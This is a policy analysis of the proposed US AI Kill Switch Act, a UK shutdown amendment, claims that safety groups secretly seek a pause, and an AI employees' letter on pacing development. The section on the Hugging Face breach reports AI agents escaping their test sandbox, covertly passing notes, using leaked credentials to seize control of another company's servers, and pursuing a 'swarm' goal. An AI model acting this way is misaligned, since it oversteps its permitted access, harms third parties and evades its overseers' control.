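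The claim that halt preparedness amounts to a pause is strongest for products. An order with no end date against a company's main model would amount to a moratorium on that model, and a company that lost most of its revenue might well stop training too. But the bill would not require anyone to stop anything on the day it became law, and the Secretary would need a separate incident and a separate order for each company.

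### Would the Hugging Face breach have counted?

Hugging Face disclosed on 16 July 2026 that an AI agent had broken into its systems. Five days later, OpenAI (2026) announced that its own models were responsible, and two days after that, Lieu and Moran introduced the bill. The released draft is dated 13 July, however, before either company had said anything in public. The breach made the bill urgent, but it can't have shaped that draft, which may be why the breach fits the bill's text so awkwardly.

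The breach began during a test of hacking ability called ExploitGym, in which AI agents must exploit software to retrieve a hidden answer. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the agents, which were supposed to work alone on isolated machines, found flaws in an internal server that let them reach the internet and leave notes for one another. On 10 July an agent found and shared login credentials that Hugging Face users had exposed publicly. Over the next two days, agents looking for the test's solutions ran code on Hugging Face's servers and took administrator-level control of several clusters. OpenAI's security team noticed on 19 July. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI never meant to release, but agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, an existing model, copied some private test data into a public dataset.

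A covered incident must happen "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". The bill's definition limits red-teaming, meaning adversarial testing, to a controlled environment. One can argue that the agents left that environment when they reached the internet, so the exclusion doesn't cover what they did on another company's servers. But the bill doesn't define "other structured testing", and ExploitGym was a structured test. The whole breach is exempt if the exclusion depends on the purpose of the exercise, but not if it depends on where the agents acted.

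OpenAI did not offer the research model to anyone. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill Into House Democratic Leadership* (2026) takes the bill to cover only systems that companies offer to third parties, but the text is less clear. The definition of a covered company includes offering a system to others, while a covered system only has to have used enough computing. OpenAI would presumably qualify as a company because of the models it sells, and the Secretary could then argue that the bill covers its unreleased models as well. This matters beyond the research model because, the day before it admitted the breach, OpenAI had described a separate incident in which it paused a pre-release model that had escaped its sandbox and posted to GitHub, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026).

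It is also debatable whether the agents had an unintended goal. At first they pursued what OpenAI had asked for, the answers to the test, by a method nobody had authorised. Later some of them dropped their own tasks to work for what they called the "swarm", which looks like an unintended goal. Breaking out of the isolated machines also looks like one of the bill's examples, altering a safety restriction without permission.

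The Secretary could probably have defended an order, and OpenAI could have made a respectable case against it. That is odd, because Lieu (2026) used this incident as his main example in *AI is already too powerful*. Congress could fix this by adding a few words that exempt tests only while they stay inside their controlled environment.

OpenAI had until about 3 August to report an incident that it noticed on 19 July. An order wouldn't have achieved much by then, because OpenAI had deactivated the research model and restricted access to it by 28 July. The reporting duty might have helped more. Agents had begun leaving notes for one another on the internal server in May, during training, and an OpenAI team noticed some of this, along with forbidden internet access, in late May. The exclusion for testing wouldn't clearly apply to events during training. If those events were covered incidents,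 a report was due by mid-June, nearly four weeks before the agents obtained the Hugging Face credentials. OpenAI's senior staff did not understand what the notes meant until much later, so the company might not have filed a report, although a reporting duty tends to make companies check for incidents.

### A larger model and no incident

Suppose a company earned $5 billion last year from its current model and has begun training a successor with $2 billion worth of computing. The run passes the $100 million threshold when it is one-twentieth complete, but the company doesn't need to notify anyone, wait for approval or show that the new model will be safe. The department could subpoena documents and check that the current model has a working switch. It couldn't stop the run, even if the Secretary had good intelligence that the successor would be dangerous, because no covered incident has occurred.

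A start-up with no revenue could train the largest model in the world without needing a kill switch, unless the Secretary had changed the definition of a covered company.

The bill is weaker than SB 1047 on models that don't exist yet, because it doesn't require a kill switch before training begins or set any conditions on release.

A Secretary determined to stop the $2 billion run could use a minor incident with the current model as grounds for an order that also covers its successor. The company would argue that halting the project because a chatbot cheated on a test is disproportionate, and it would probably win. The Secretary could also write the rules on shutdown capability so strictly that nobody could meet them, and then go to court over the violation. Both approaches would abuse the Act's text, and a company could challenge them in court.

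The government's most plausible way to stop a training run is to wait for the new model to misbehave during it. OpenAI's account suggests that this isn't unlikely. In one run that contributed to the research model, forbidden communication between agents and their probing of the systems around them both increased as training went on. If the bill covers unreleased models, an agent that slipped past its restrictions in training could justify an order to stop inference, which would halt the reinforcement learning. That would give the government real power over training, but only after something had gone wrong in that particular run, so it would be closer to a factory inspector's power to stop a machine than to a pause.

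OpenAI's response to the breach went further than any action the bill lists. It paused reinforcement learning on the latest models it intended to release, and its largest planned run was still on hold in late August.

### The British amendment

In May 2026 Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, proposed a different kind of kill switch in the United Kingdom. The government had introduced a bill in November 2025 that would bring certain data centres under compulsory security rules, as the law firm Gowling WLG's *Regulating data centres* explains. Sobel's New Clause 12 would have let ministers take "last-resort powers" to shut down data centres or the AI systems running in them. Computer Weekly's *MPs propose ‘kill switch’ to shut down rogue AI systems* reported that 11 MPs and ControlAI, a group that campaigns for stricter AI regulation, supported the clause, but that the government had not endorsed it.

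The British trigger was much narrower than the American one. Under UK Parliament's *Amendment NC12 to Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026), a minister would need reasonable grounds to believe that an AI system had caused or contributed to a compromise of an important network, and that the compromise posed a catastrophic risk, such as large-scale disruption of essential services or severe harm to human life. A cheating coding agent would fall far short of that test. But the minister could act before the worst of the harm had happened, and could close a whole data centre, including any training runs inside it.

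The clause also covered practical matters that H.R. 9917 leaves out. Data centres would have had to install the necessary equipment, keep a secure line to the minister and hold regular emergency drills. Before reopening, they would have had to complete a post-mortem and take steps to prevent a repeat, which gave at least an outline of how a shutdown would end. The minister would have had to report to Parliament within seven days and try to arrange a debate in both Houses. Breaking the rules would have been a criminal offence.

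Computer Weekly described a right to challenge a shutdown in the High Court, which could cancel the requirements or award compensation. But the legal text expressly grants this right only against enforcement, when officials close premises or turn systems off because they suspect an operator of breaking the rules. An operator who obeyed the original order at once might have had to rely on ordinary judicial review.

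ControlAI's founder, Andrea Miotti, said the amendment would also help if the government believed that someone was developing superintelligent AI on British soil. The text doesn't support this well, because a minister could have acted only if a network had already been compromised, and developing a powerful system doesn't compromise a network. Superintelligence appears only in a list of subjects that ministers would have had to report on every six months. As with the American bill, a supporter described a power to respond as a power to stop something dangerous in advance.

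Sobel made the case again in a debate on 2 June, when he named AI and data centres as one of two kinds of national emergency that Britain had to prepare for (Parallel Parliament, *Preparedness for National Emergencies Debate*, 2026). MPs debated his clause with many others on 16 June (Westminster Brief, *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill*, 2026). They voted on three proposed changes, not including Sobel's, and the government defeated all three (Valerie Vaz MP, *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill*). That in effect ended the clause's chances in the Commons. The bill passed and went to the House of Lords, where members were still tabling amendments in late August (UK Parliament, *Running List of All Amendments in Grand Committee*, 2026).

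Even without Sobel's clause, the bill lets ministers give directions to regulated bodies on national security grounds. It is uncertain whether a minister could use such a direction to switch off an AI system, but doing so would resemble the Commerce Department's June order against Anthropic. Drafting a specific power can add safeguards to something a government might attempt anyway.

### Where the bill stands in December 2026

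H.R. 9917 is still in the House Committee on Homeland Security and has not had a recorded vote. By 19 October it had 12 cosponsors, two of them Republicans, Moran and Anna Paulina Luna of Florida.

Lieu wants Congress to pass the bill in the lame duck session, between the November election and the start of the new Congress in January, and told Bloomberg Government on 9 November that "it can be done." The bill is competing for attention with the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill on audits, transparency and incident reporting that, as introduced, would stop states from adding their own obligations in those areas. Lieu has said he would reject a bill that stops states from going beyond federal standards, and his kill switch bill leaves state AI laws alone.

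If the session ends without a vote, the bill lapses and Lieu will have to introduce it again. His position will be stronger by then, because House Democrats elected him caucus chair, their fourth-highest post, on 18 November and will take control of the House in January. The Senate may be harder, since Rand Paul alone blocked Kennedy's kill switch bill there in September.

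## Why did opponents call the kill switch bill a cover for a pause?

Most opponents of the AI Kill Switch Act didn't call it a cover for a pause. In the summer of 2026, they usually complained that it gave officials too much discretion and would make AI systems less secure. Jordan Schachtel came closest to the stealth-pause accusation in an article for the conservative website American Greatness, later reposted by ZeroHedge. He argued that the groups endorsing the bill were largely a single funding network and that some of them had long wanted AI stopped. His version of the hidden-aim claim concerns the bill's supporters more than its text.

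Lieu told CNBC two weeks after introducing the bill that "we don't slow down how they build their models," and he compared it to crash testing. A product recall is a better comparison, since carmakers crash-test a car before they sell it and the Act applies only after a model has misbehaved. But he was right that the Act doesn't limit the size of the models a company may train. That rebuts most of the equivalence claim but not Schachtel's argument, which could be true even of a bill that stopped nothing.

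### Five endorsers and one funder

Congressman Ted Lieu's press release included statements from five organisations that campaign for rules on advanced AI: the AI Policy Network, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), ControlAI, the Alliance for Secure AI and the Future of Life Institute. Schachtel's case against them, as condensed in Note's *The Manufactured 'Bipartisan' Push For An AI Kill Switch*, begins with Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, the foundation through which the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz gives away his fortune. Schachtel describes it as a primary funder of ARI, the Alliance and the Future of Life Institute, so in his account one man largely funds a seemingly broad coalition. He blames effective altruism and its fear of an AI catastrophe.

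He is wrong about the Future of Life Institute. Its largest gift by far came in 2021 from Vitalik Buterin, a co-creator of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, who gave it tokens then worth about $665 million. Open Philanthropy gave it about $2 million, most of it in 2015. The summary also doesn't connect ControlAI or the AI Policy Network to Coefficient Giving, which leaves two of the five endorsers that might depend on Moskovitz's money.

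Even the research that critics of this movement rely on describes several donors. David Sacks made much the same argument as Schachtel in November 2025, when he wrote on X that public distrust of AI was manufactured. He cited Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a scholar of tech culture who has documented hundreds of groups promoting strict regulation or moratoriums. Fortune (2025) reported that she traced much of their money to a small circle that included Moskovitz, Buterin, Jaan Tallinn of Skype and Sam Bankman-Fried, the convicted founder of the crypto exchange FTX.

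A weaker version of Schachtel's point still holds after the correction. These donors share an outlook, and five endorsements from groups in one small field are weaker evidence of broad support for a bill than five from unconnected groups would be. The release listed no union, church or business association. The Organic Consumers Association later asked members, on its *Take Action* page, to press their representatives to cosponsor the bill. That group has spent decades fighting Monsanto and is hard to fit into an effective altruist network, but it is only one group.

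The release also has a mistake in its closing list of supporters, which names "AI and National Security Lead", the job title of Future of Life Institute spokesman Hamza Chaudhry, instead of the institute itself. This is much more likely to be a clumsy edit than an attempt to hide the institute's involvement, because the initials FLI appear beside Chaudhry's statement just above the list.

Schachtel's claim that some of the endorsers want to stop AI is better supported. The Future of Life Institute followed its 2023 pause letter with another calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, which had more than 50,000 signatories by the time the Center for AI Safety described it in its newsletter. Schachtel also writes that ControlAI advocates prohibition "openly". But this evidence also shows that these two groups aren't hiding their aim, since they campaign for it in public. Schachtel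 has shown that people who want a prohibition support this bill. That may be a reason to take the slope claim seriously, although campaigners tend to overrate the steps they have just won.

He could have argued instead that the groups tell different audiences different things. In the press release, Chaudhry backed the bill as a way "to guarantee American leadership in AI" and didn't mention prohibition. A congressional aide who read only that statement would be misled about the institute, though a quick search would correct the impression. Connor Leahy of ControlAI was more candid. He called the bill "a great step in the right direction" and said that the risk of extinction from superintelligence needed more work. Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network said nearly the opposite, that "Brakes are the reason cars go fast" and that the bill would let American AI accelerate.

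One would expect statements this different from organisations that support the same bill for different reasons. A determined sceptic could dismiss Beall's statement because a secret pause campaigner would say the same thing, but by that reasoning no public statement could ever count against the charge.

Even if all five endorsing groups wanted a moratorium, it wouldn't follow that the bill's sponsors, Lieu and Moran, did. Moran said that AI "is going to keep advancing, and it should". A critic would have to show that the groups wrote the bill or that its sponsors had adopted the groups' aims, and a list of donors shows neither.

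Schachtel also argues that OpenAI gains from exaggerated dangers and that the Act would mainly help established labs. As in the fight over SB 1047, this is hard to reconcile with the accusation that the bill's supporters want AI stopped. The two accusations can both be true, just as American preachers and illegal liquor sellers both supported bans on Sunday alcohol sales, the preachers for moral reasons and the sellers for profit. But in that case the companies are using the activists and don't want a pause themselves.

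Klonick (2026), in *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out*, made a more careful version of the point about OpenAI, arguing that self-serving hype about the Hugging Face breach was steering regulators towards the wrong fixes. Companies gain from making their products sound powerful. But Hugging Face disclosed the breach before OpenAI took responsibility for it, and OpenAI then delayed its largest planned training run, which makes publicity a less likely motive.

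The bill's text doesn't fit the moat theory well either, since it spares start-ups unless the Secretary of Homeland Security lowers the revenue threshold in a yearly revision. Schachtel is right to worry about those revisions. His complaint that companies would lack timely recourse or judicial review is only partly right. They could challenge an order in a federal appeals court, but it would ordinarily stay in force during the case.

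### What shared funding can prove

Suppose that 100 groups support AI safety bills and that 20 of them secretly want a pause. If a foundation funds 12 of those 20 and 40 of the other 80, then 12 of its 52 grantees, or 23%, have a hidden aim. That is close to the 20% among all the groups, so a critic learns almost nothing from the fact that a group received a grant. If the foundation funds the same 12 but only 8 of the other 80, the figure is 60%, and the critic has good reason to be suspicious. The strength of the evidence therefore depends heavily on whom else the foundation funds, which a list of its most alarming grantees leaves out.

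Coefficient Giving looks more like the first foundation. As Open Philanthropy, it gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017, in part to have a say in the lab's approach to safety. It also paid to set up Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which studies AI and national security and doesn't campaign for a pause. Moskovitz was also an early investor in Anthropic. Someone determined to stop frontier AI would be unlikely to spend money this way.

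Some facts about funding would be much stronger evidence. A funder might ask in a grant agreement for a moratorium campaign presented as something else, or drop a grantee for opposing a pause. A group might delete the word "pause" from its website in the month the money arrived. Each of these would connect the money to the aim of a pause or to hiding that aim. Without such a connection, it is guilt by association to infer that a group wants AI stopped because it takes money from someone who also pays people who want that.

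Funding matters more for endorsements than for arguments. When ARI calls a bill sensible, the listener is partly relying on ARI's judgement and independence, so it is fair to ask who pays its staff. But anyone can check a claim that the bill's definition of an incident is too broad by reading the definition, whether Moskovitz or Marc Andreessen paid for the argument.

Funding doesn't prove motive on the other side either. Woolf's *How MAGA learned to love AI safety* reported that Meta, Andreessen Horowitz, Perplexity AI and OpenAI's Greg Brockman had jointly pledged $200 million in August 2025 to two political committees that would target politicians sceptical of AI. By Schachtel's reasoning, every candidate those committees help secretly wants AI companies to answer to nobody. Some may, but the donations don't show it. The headline of the R Street Institute's *Tech-backed think tanks join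 on letter opposing Senate chatbot bill* describes the Abundance Institute, the Competitive Enterprise Institute, NetChoice and seven other signatories as "tech-backed". Their letter argued that small companies often can't absorb compliance costs that large ones can, and the signatories' donors have no bearing on whether that's true.

Some on the right are also suspicious of industry money. Michael Toscano of the Institute for Family Studies, a conservative research group, told The Daily Signal that the Trump administration opposed any legislation that would make AI companies unhappy. If that is too crude an account of the administration's motives, Schachtel's account of the endorsers is too crude as well.

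### Republicans with their own reasons

Many people support AI rules for reasons unrelated to effective altruism, including Republicans who think the movement is bizarre or have never heard of it. We would expect few such supporters if effective altruist money had manufactured the demand for those rules.

The clearest test came in the summer of 2025, when Trump's budget bill included a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI. According to Woolf, Angela Paxton, a Republican state senator in Texas and a former teacher and school counsellor, wrote an open letter against the ban because it would undo a new Texas law protecting children. She wanted "light touch" rules that would not inhibit innovation. Sarah Huckabee Sanders, the governor of Arkansas and Trump's former press secretary, and 16 other governors signed a letter saying they supported "American AI dominance" but not a provision that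 took away states' powers. Senator Josh Hawley, Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene and Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist, also fought the ban, and the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it.

Religious conservatives had other objections. Joe Allen, who works with Bannon, called trying to build something greater than the human mind "among the most blasphemous endeavors". A group of Christian ministers wrote to the White House asking for responsible acceleration and said they did not want AI to slow down. It seems unlikely that either position came from a San Francisco foundation.

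This support continued into 2026. In March, 50 Republican state lawmakers wrote to Trump to defend state laws on the risks at leading AI labs as "fully consistent with conservative principles", according to Axios' *White House puts red state AI laws under scrutiny* (2026). In September, Solender's *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (2026) reported that Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal were pressing congressional leaders for a vote on their own AI bill.

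The network account can explain some of this. ARI and the AI Policy Network both opposed the ban on state laws, and money can help lawmakers who already agree with a cause find one another and get their facts right. But these Republicans have less in common with the kill switch bill's supporters than it may seem. Most of them were defending children or states' rights, and neither cause commits them to supporting a federal power to shut models down. Senator Rand Paul was consistent in opposing the ban on state laws in 2025 and blocking Kennedy's kill switch bill in 2026, since both positions limited what the federal government could do.

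Bannon signed the Future of Life Institute's call to prohibit superintelligence, as did Susan Rice, President Obama's former national security adviser, according to Marketing AI Institute's *AI Godfathers, Steve Bannon, and Prince Harry Agree on One Thing*. His signature counts against the idea that one billionaire invented the wish to stop AI. But it should not reassure anyone who fears a pause, because it means the wish is more widespread than Schachtel thinks. The public seems to share some of it. In the September Politico poll that Frazier cites, six in ten US adults saw at least a moderate risk that AI would someday destroy humanity. That is better evidence than the 86% support for a shutdown requirement quoted in Lieu's press release, because that figure came from the AI Policy Institute, which campaigns for AI regulation.

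### Objections that would hold without a pause

Critics who focused on the bill rather than its endorsers' motives had three main complaints. One was that it would give the government arbitrary power. Jeff Charles made this complaint in Townhall's *Skynet Panic or Power Grab?* (2026), published the day after the bill was introduced, with a headline warning that the government could shut down AI "on a whim". That exaggerates, since the article lists the bill's triggers, including ten deaths or $100 million in damage, but by less than it seems, because the loosest trigger could arguably cover a coding agent that cheats on a test.

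But an official could abuse this power without wanting a pause. A Secretary who was enthusiastic about AI might still use it to punish a company that had criticised the president, or to help a favoured rival. The first person to hold the power would be Markwayne Mullin, Trump's Homeland Security Secretary, who serves an administration that opposes slowing AI. Giving it to him would be an odd choice for anyone who wanted a moratorium soon, though someone more patient could be waiting for another president.

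Lieu answered the arbitrary-power objection by arguing that the government already improvises. In June, Lieu wrote, the Commerce Department had no defined risk thresholds and no option between inaction and "a shutdown felt around the world". This is a good reply to people who think rejecting the bill would leave officials without the power, but it would be better if the bill's own thresholds were tighter.

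The security objection came from *The AI Kill Switch Act is repeating the Clipper Chip's mistakes*, an opinion article in CyberScoop. It calls kill switches backdoors, meaning deliberate weaknesses that defenders must protect for ever, and compares them to the Clipper Chip, the 1990s encryption device that Nvidia had also cited. It concedes that the Clipper Chip threatened the secrecy of messages, whereas a kill switch threatens the availability of a service that banks, water systems and power grids may come to depend on.

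The comparison is also weaker because the Clipper Chip gave the government its own means of access, whereas under the Act the department would order the company to switch off the model itself. No official would hold a key that a hacker could steal. The main danger is that regulations demanding speed might lead a company to build a single command that stops everything within seconds, and that an intruder might find it. The risk would depend on the department's rules, which could reduce it by requiring several people to approve a shutdown.

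The article's commercial argument is harder to answer. It argues that foreign governments won't want to run American AI agents that Washington could order offline, and notes that Europe is already developing alternatives. The State Department evidently took the worry seriously. Politico noted that Secretary of State Marco Rubio had asked American diplomats to push back on talk of a "kill switch" on US technology, which Reuters had reported on 22 July, the day before Lieu and Moran introduced their bill. So the June restrictions had already done some of the damage without any new statute. A law with defined triggers might calm foreign customers, though probably not if its name included "kill switch".

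The third objection concerned emergencies. The Washington Examiner's *An 'AI kill switch' won't stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026), whose authors describe themselves as lawyers and technologists, imagines a rogue AI that has disabled air traffic control, is attacking the electricity grid and has changed the passwords on its servers so its operators can't get in. They argue that a switch that depends on those operators would fail in the case its supporters fear most, and would create new dangers for infrastructure the rest of the time.

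Their scenario shows that a switch needs to work without the passwords, for instance by cutting the power or network connection to a data centre. It doesn't show that a switch is useless in milder cases. OpenAI, for example, was able to deactivate the model responsible for the Hugging Face breach after finding out about it. But they are right that regulators could treat a kill switch as a substitute for making systems secure, and that shutting down a model in an emergency could hurt people who rely on it.

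Both opinion articles call for other AI safeguards. The CyberScoop article supports mandatory red-teaming, stronger security requirements and clear liability rules. The Examiner article, which the International Center for Law & Economics lists as work by its affiliates, calls for rigorous testing and systems designed to be secure from the start. Mandatory testing before release could delay a model for months, depending on how a regulator wrote the rules, while the Kill Switch Act wouldn't delay its release at all. Someone who only wanted to avoid a pause might well prefer the bill to its critics' alternatives.

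### What the companies and the White House said

AI companies said little in public about the bill when it appeared. Reuters' *White House monitors OpenAI's 'rogue' AI incident, lawmakers propose 'kill switch'* (2026), Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* (2026) and Politico's coverage quoted no company or trade association on it. It would have been a bad time to object, because OpenAI had admitted two days earlier that its models had hacked another company.

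The trade associations were also running a bigger campaign against state AI laws. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) shows the Computer & Communications Industry Association still pushing in late November for federal rules that would override them, after defeats in the Senate and in Connecticut. The Kill Switch Act does not change state laws, so it neither helps nor harms that campaign. A large company that can already turn off its own models may well find fifty sets of state rules more burdensome than the Act.

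The best-known objection from someone in the industry came from Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates, who spoke for himself. *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress* (Giella, 2026) reports that he wanted policymakers to require monitoring and told NBC that AI systems could not yet take over computers on their own and resist being shut down. He said the discussion showed how "nontechnical" some people were. The Hugging Face agents, however, had taken control of another company's computers on their own. Gates was right that people could still shut them down, but the bill is meant to ensure that they still can.

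The White House took no position on the bill when it appeared. An official told Reuters only that Michael Kratsios, Trump's technology adviser, had been briefed on the OpenAI incident and was monitoring it. More generally, the administration argued that heavy restrictions could make the United States less competitive, according to *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026), a report reproduced by Rep. Ted Lieu's office.

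Trump had earlier spoken in favour of an AI kill switch, and the Future of Life Institute called his remarks "exactly right". In September he rejected calls to slow AI development, citing competition with China. He evidently doesn't think that supporting a kill switch commits him to a pause. Nor does Kennedy, whose own kill switch bill would have let the companies decide whether to use the switch.

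House Speaker Mike Johnson opposed a moratorium in two television interviews on 13 September and said that AI companies had a corporate responsibility to make their products safe, according to Saunders (2026), in *AIPolitics 29*. The night before, after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower development, Sacks told the company to go ahead and slow down, since it was the frontier. Both men were arguing against an open proposal to slow AI development, so neither needed to accuse anyone of hiding one.

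## Why was a letter asking for the option to slow AI read as a call to pause?

On 28 July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of AI companies asked the US government to help build the means of slowing AI, in case the world ever needs them. Within days, newspapers and critics described their letter, "Pacing the Frontier", as a request to slow down now. Many had shortened the request so much that its meaning changed. The mistake was understandable, though, because Anthropic had used the word "pause" eight weeks earlier and some signatories do want a slowdown soon.

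### Anthropic's June essay

Marina Favaro and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark wrote the company's essay of 4 June. They were worried about recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs and trains its own successor with little or no human direction. Anthropic reported that by May its model Claude was writing more than 80% of the code added to the company's codebase, and that the typical engineer was adding eight times as much code a day as in 2024. It admitted that counting lines of code almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. On CNN, Clark compared the situation to driving a car in which "all I have is a gas pedal" (Quartz, 2026).

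Anthropic wanted the world to have the option to slow or stop AI development, but it did not offer to stop alone. It argued that one lab stopping by itself would only change which company was in front, and that a pause would achieve more if several well-funded labs in different countries stopped on the same terms and could check on one another. The company cited the treaty on intermediate-range nuclear missiles as evidence that rivals can build such checks, though it conceded that they had taken decades.

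Much of the coverage left out the word "option". Fortune's headline described Anthropic as urging "a global pause on development", and SiliconANGLE (2026) presented a worldwide agreement to pause or slow down as the company's solution. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced* was more careful, reporting that Anthropic wanted the labs to prepare for a coordinated slowdown. But Anthropic had written that slowing the technology "would likely be a good thing" if it could be done effectively, so readers who concluded that the company favoured a slowdown were right except that they left out this condition.

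The essay also appeared three days after Anthropic, then valued by investors at $965 billion, had confidentially filed to go public. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic warns AI could soon build itself without human involvement* that some observers wondered whether the essay was meant to stir up hype before the share sale. She also noted that in February Anthropic had dropped its promise never to train a model without first guaranteeing that its safety measures were adequate. "I don't think it's a genuine call to slow down," the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa told Scientific American. *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026), from Fudan University in Shanghai, added that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had not signed the 2023 pause letter, and that the company released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 five days after the essay.

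The timing is a fair reason for suspicion, and the figures about Claude must have appealed to investors. But the marketing theory only works if investors believed the figures and ignored the proposal, because a company that expects to stop training if its rivals do is a riskier investment than one that doesn't. Anthropic also didn't change its view of pausing to suit the sale. When it dropped the promise in February, its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, said that stopping alone "wouldn't actually help anyone", which is essentially the June argument.

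Giansiracusa thinks that Anthropic talks about a pause but doesn't want one. This is also the opposite of the stealth-pause charge, which is that advocates of preparedness secretly want a pause. Both can't be true of the same company at once, so evidence for either counts against the other.

### The request and the word "pace"

*Pacing the Frontier* (2026), the short statement signed in July, does not use the word "pause". The signatories wrote that leading companies believe they may be close to automating AI research, that the technology could then advance faster than people's ability to understand or control it, and that competition keeps any one company or country from slowing down alone. Society therefore "may need the option to buy time". They asked only that the US government back an international project to build the technical and institutional tools "needed to deliberately pace the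 frontier of automated AI development". They did not propose a threshold, trigger or date.

On the first day 1,134 people signed, 267 of them anonymously, according to akrolsmir's (2026) saved copy of the list, *Pacing the Frontier — signatories and comments*. Of these, 533 were from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. The signatories included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Meta AI's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao and Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer Jasjeet Sekhon. Willison noted a total of 1,324 on 2 August, and a column in the Deseret News, a Utah newspaper, gave 1,376 at about the same time, the highest count on record.

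The signatories were a small minority at their companies. Andrew Trask divided the signatures by LinkedIn headcounts and got 9.8% for Anthropic, 3.3% for OpenAI and 1.9% for Google. But the list included many more senior people than those figures suggest, and both Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the letter. OpenAI added that AI development might one day accelerate so much that the world would have to pace it. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told reporters the next day that the company had helped shape the wording and that he had discussed the "need to pace it" with the White House. He wanted governments, not companies, to hold the tools and make the decisions.

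Zvi Mowshowitz, who endorsed the letter, thought choosing "pace" over "pause", "slowdown" or "shutdown" was one of its cleverest moves. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* he argued that the word let people sign who weren't ready to slow anything yet. Nate Soares of MIRI called "pace" a "weasel-word" and would have asked for the option to stop. Mowshowitz accepted that asking for that would have lost a lot of signatures.

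If governments agreed on a way to measure how much computing each lab gives to AI systems that do AI research, they could use it to hold every lab at today's level, cut that level by half or end this use of computing entirely. A critic can therefore reasonably say that the option to slow AI includes the option to pause it. That doesn't mean the people who asked for the option want a pause.

A strict limit on "automated AI development" would be close to a limit on all AI development at a company where a model already writes more than 80% of the new code. The phrase sounds like a further concession because it seems to exempt research that people do themselves, but there may be little of that left at such a company.

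### How the press shortened it

Some reporters described the letter accurately. In July, the Fortune reporter who had covered the June essay wrote that employees wanted tools to slow AI development "if it ever becomes necessary". Nolan's *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026) also quoted Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the employees and said "they don't want a pause". The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* stated that the letter was not a call to stop.

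Others dropped the condition. MediaPost's *AI Innovators Call For Slowdown, Could Stifle Ad Industry* (2026) told advertisers that the signatories were urging the government to slow AI development. The Deseret columnist, who admired the letter, summed up the request as "Slow down the development of AI models" until people can be sure of controlling them, which describes a moratorium with an end condition. The columnist then quoted the sentence about the option to buy time in the next paragraph. A sympathetic reader with the text to hand made the same mistake as hostile ones, which suggests that malice isn't needed to explain it. A request for the ability to slow AI becomes a request to slow it when a few words are removed, and headline writers will usually cut them.

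The conservative Washington Free Beacon's article *The Perils of Pausing AI* quoted the request accurately, though it credited the letter to "thousands" of employees. It then discussed a proposal by Sebastian Mallaby, the biographer of DeepMind's Demis Hassabis, for an AI version of the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and Senator Sanders's recent demand that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta "pause AI development". The article started from the claim that AI's biggest supporters and critics now agreed that companies must stop pushing the frontier, and it called its targets "the pausers". Its main argument was that the nuclear treaty had failed, because five states had the bomb when it took effect and four more have acquired it since. Four in more than half a century is a better record than the article suggests. If treaties can't restrain anyone, the tools the signatories asked for would be useless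 and could hardly bring about a pause.

The bill that Sanders introduced with Representative Ocasio-Cortez in March is openly a moratorium. Its sponsors use the word in its title and say they want to stop a global race. According to the Free Beacon, it would ban the construction of more AI computing capacity in the United States, along with related exports. The bill would impose limits as soon as it took effect, whereas the tools in the letter would restrain nobody until governments built them and agreed to use them.

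The Sanders bill would stop less than its name implies, because companies could go on training models in the data centres they already have. But Anthropic expects that if AI systems ever take over AI research, progress will depend mainly on how much computing power they can get. A ban on new data centres would then be a crude way of pacing frontier AI development, imposed by one country with no means of checking on the others. A signatory who wants international pacing could oppose the bill for that reason.

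Representative Lieu also linked the letter to his kill switch bill, The Next Web reported. This was an obvious step for a sponsor looking for support, but the two proposals have little in common. His bill would let an American official shut down one company's model after an incident, while the signatories wanted a way for several countries to slow the whole field together. Lieu's link gave critics a reason to treat the letter and the bill as parts of one campaign, though signing the letter committed nobody to supporting the bill.

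### China, stopping alone and the moat

The economist Christian Catalini asked, "If the US labs pace themselves, why would China wait?" The signatories had partly answered this by writing that no country would slow down alone and asking for an international effort. Dean Ball, a signatory who is now OpenAI's head of strategic futures, thought an agreement between the United States and China would be enough to begin with. That leaves open whether China would join. The day before the letter appeared, China's commerce ministry had accused the United States of "AI hegemonism", according to The AI Daily Brief's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026). The Internet Governance Project had raised a more fundamental version of this objection in June, arguing that the hard part is getting rival states to commit, however good the verification methods are. It also warned that an effective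 pause would involve surveillance and control of computing worldwide, an objection that applies to the tools themselves even if nobody ever uses them to pause.

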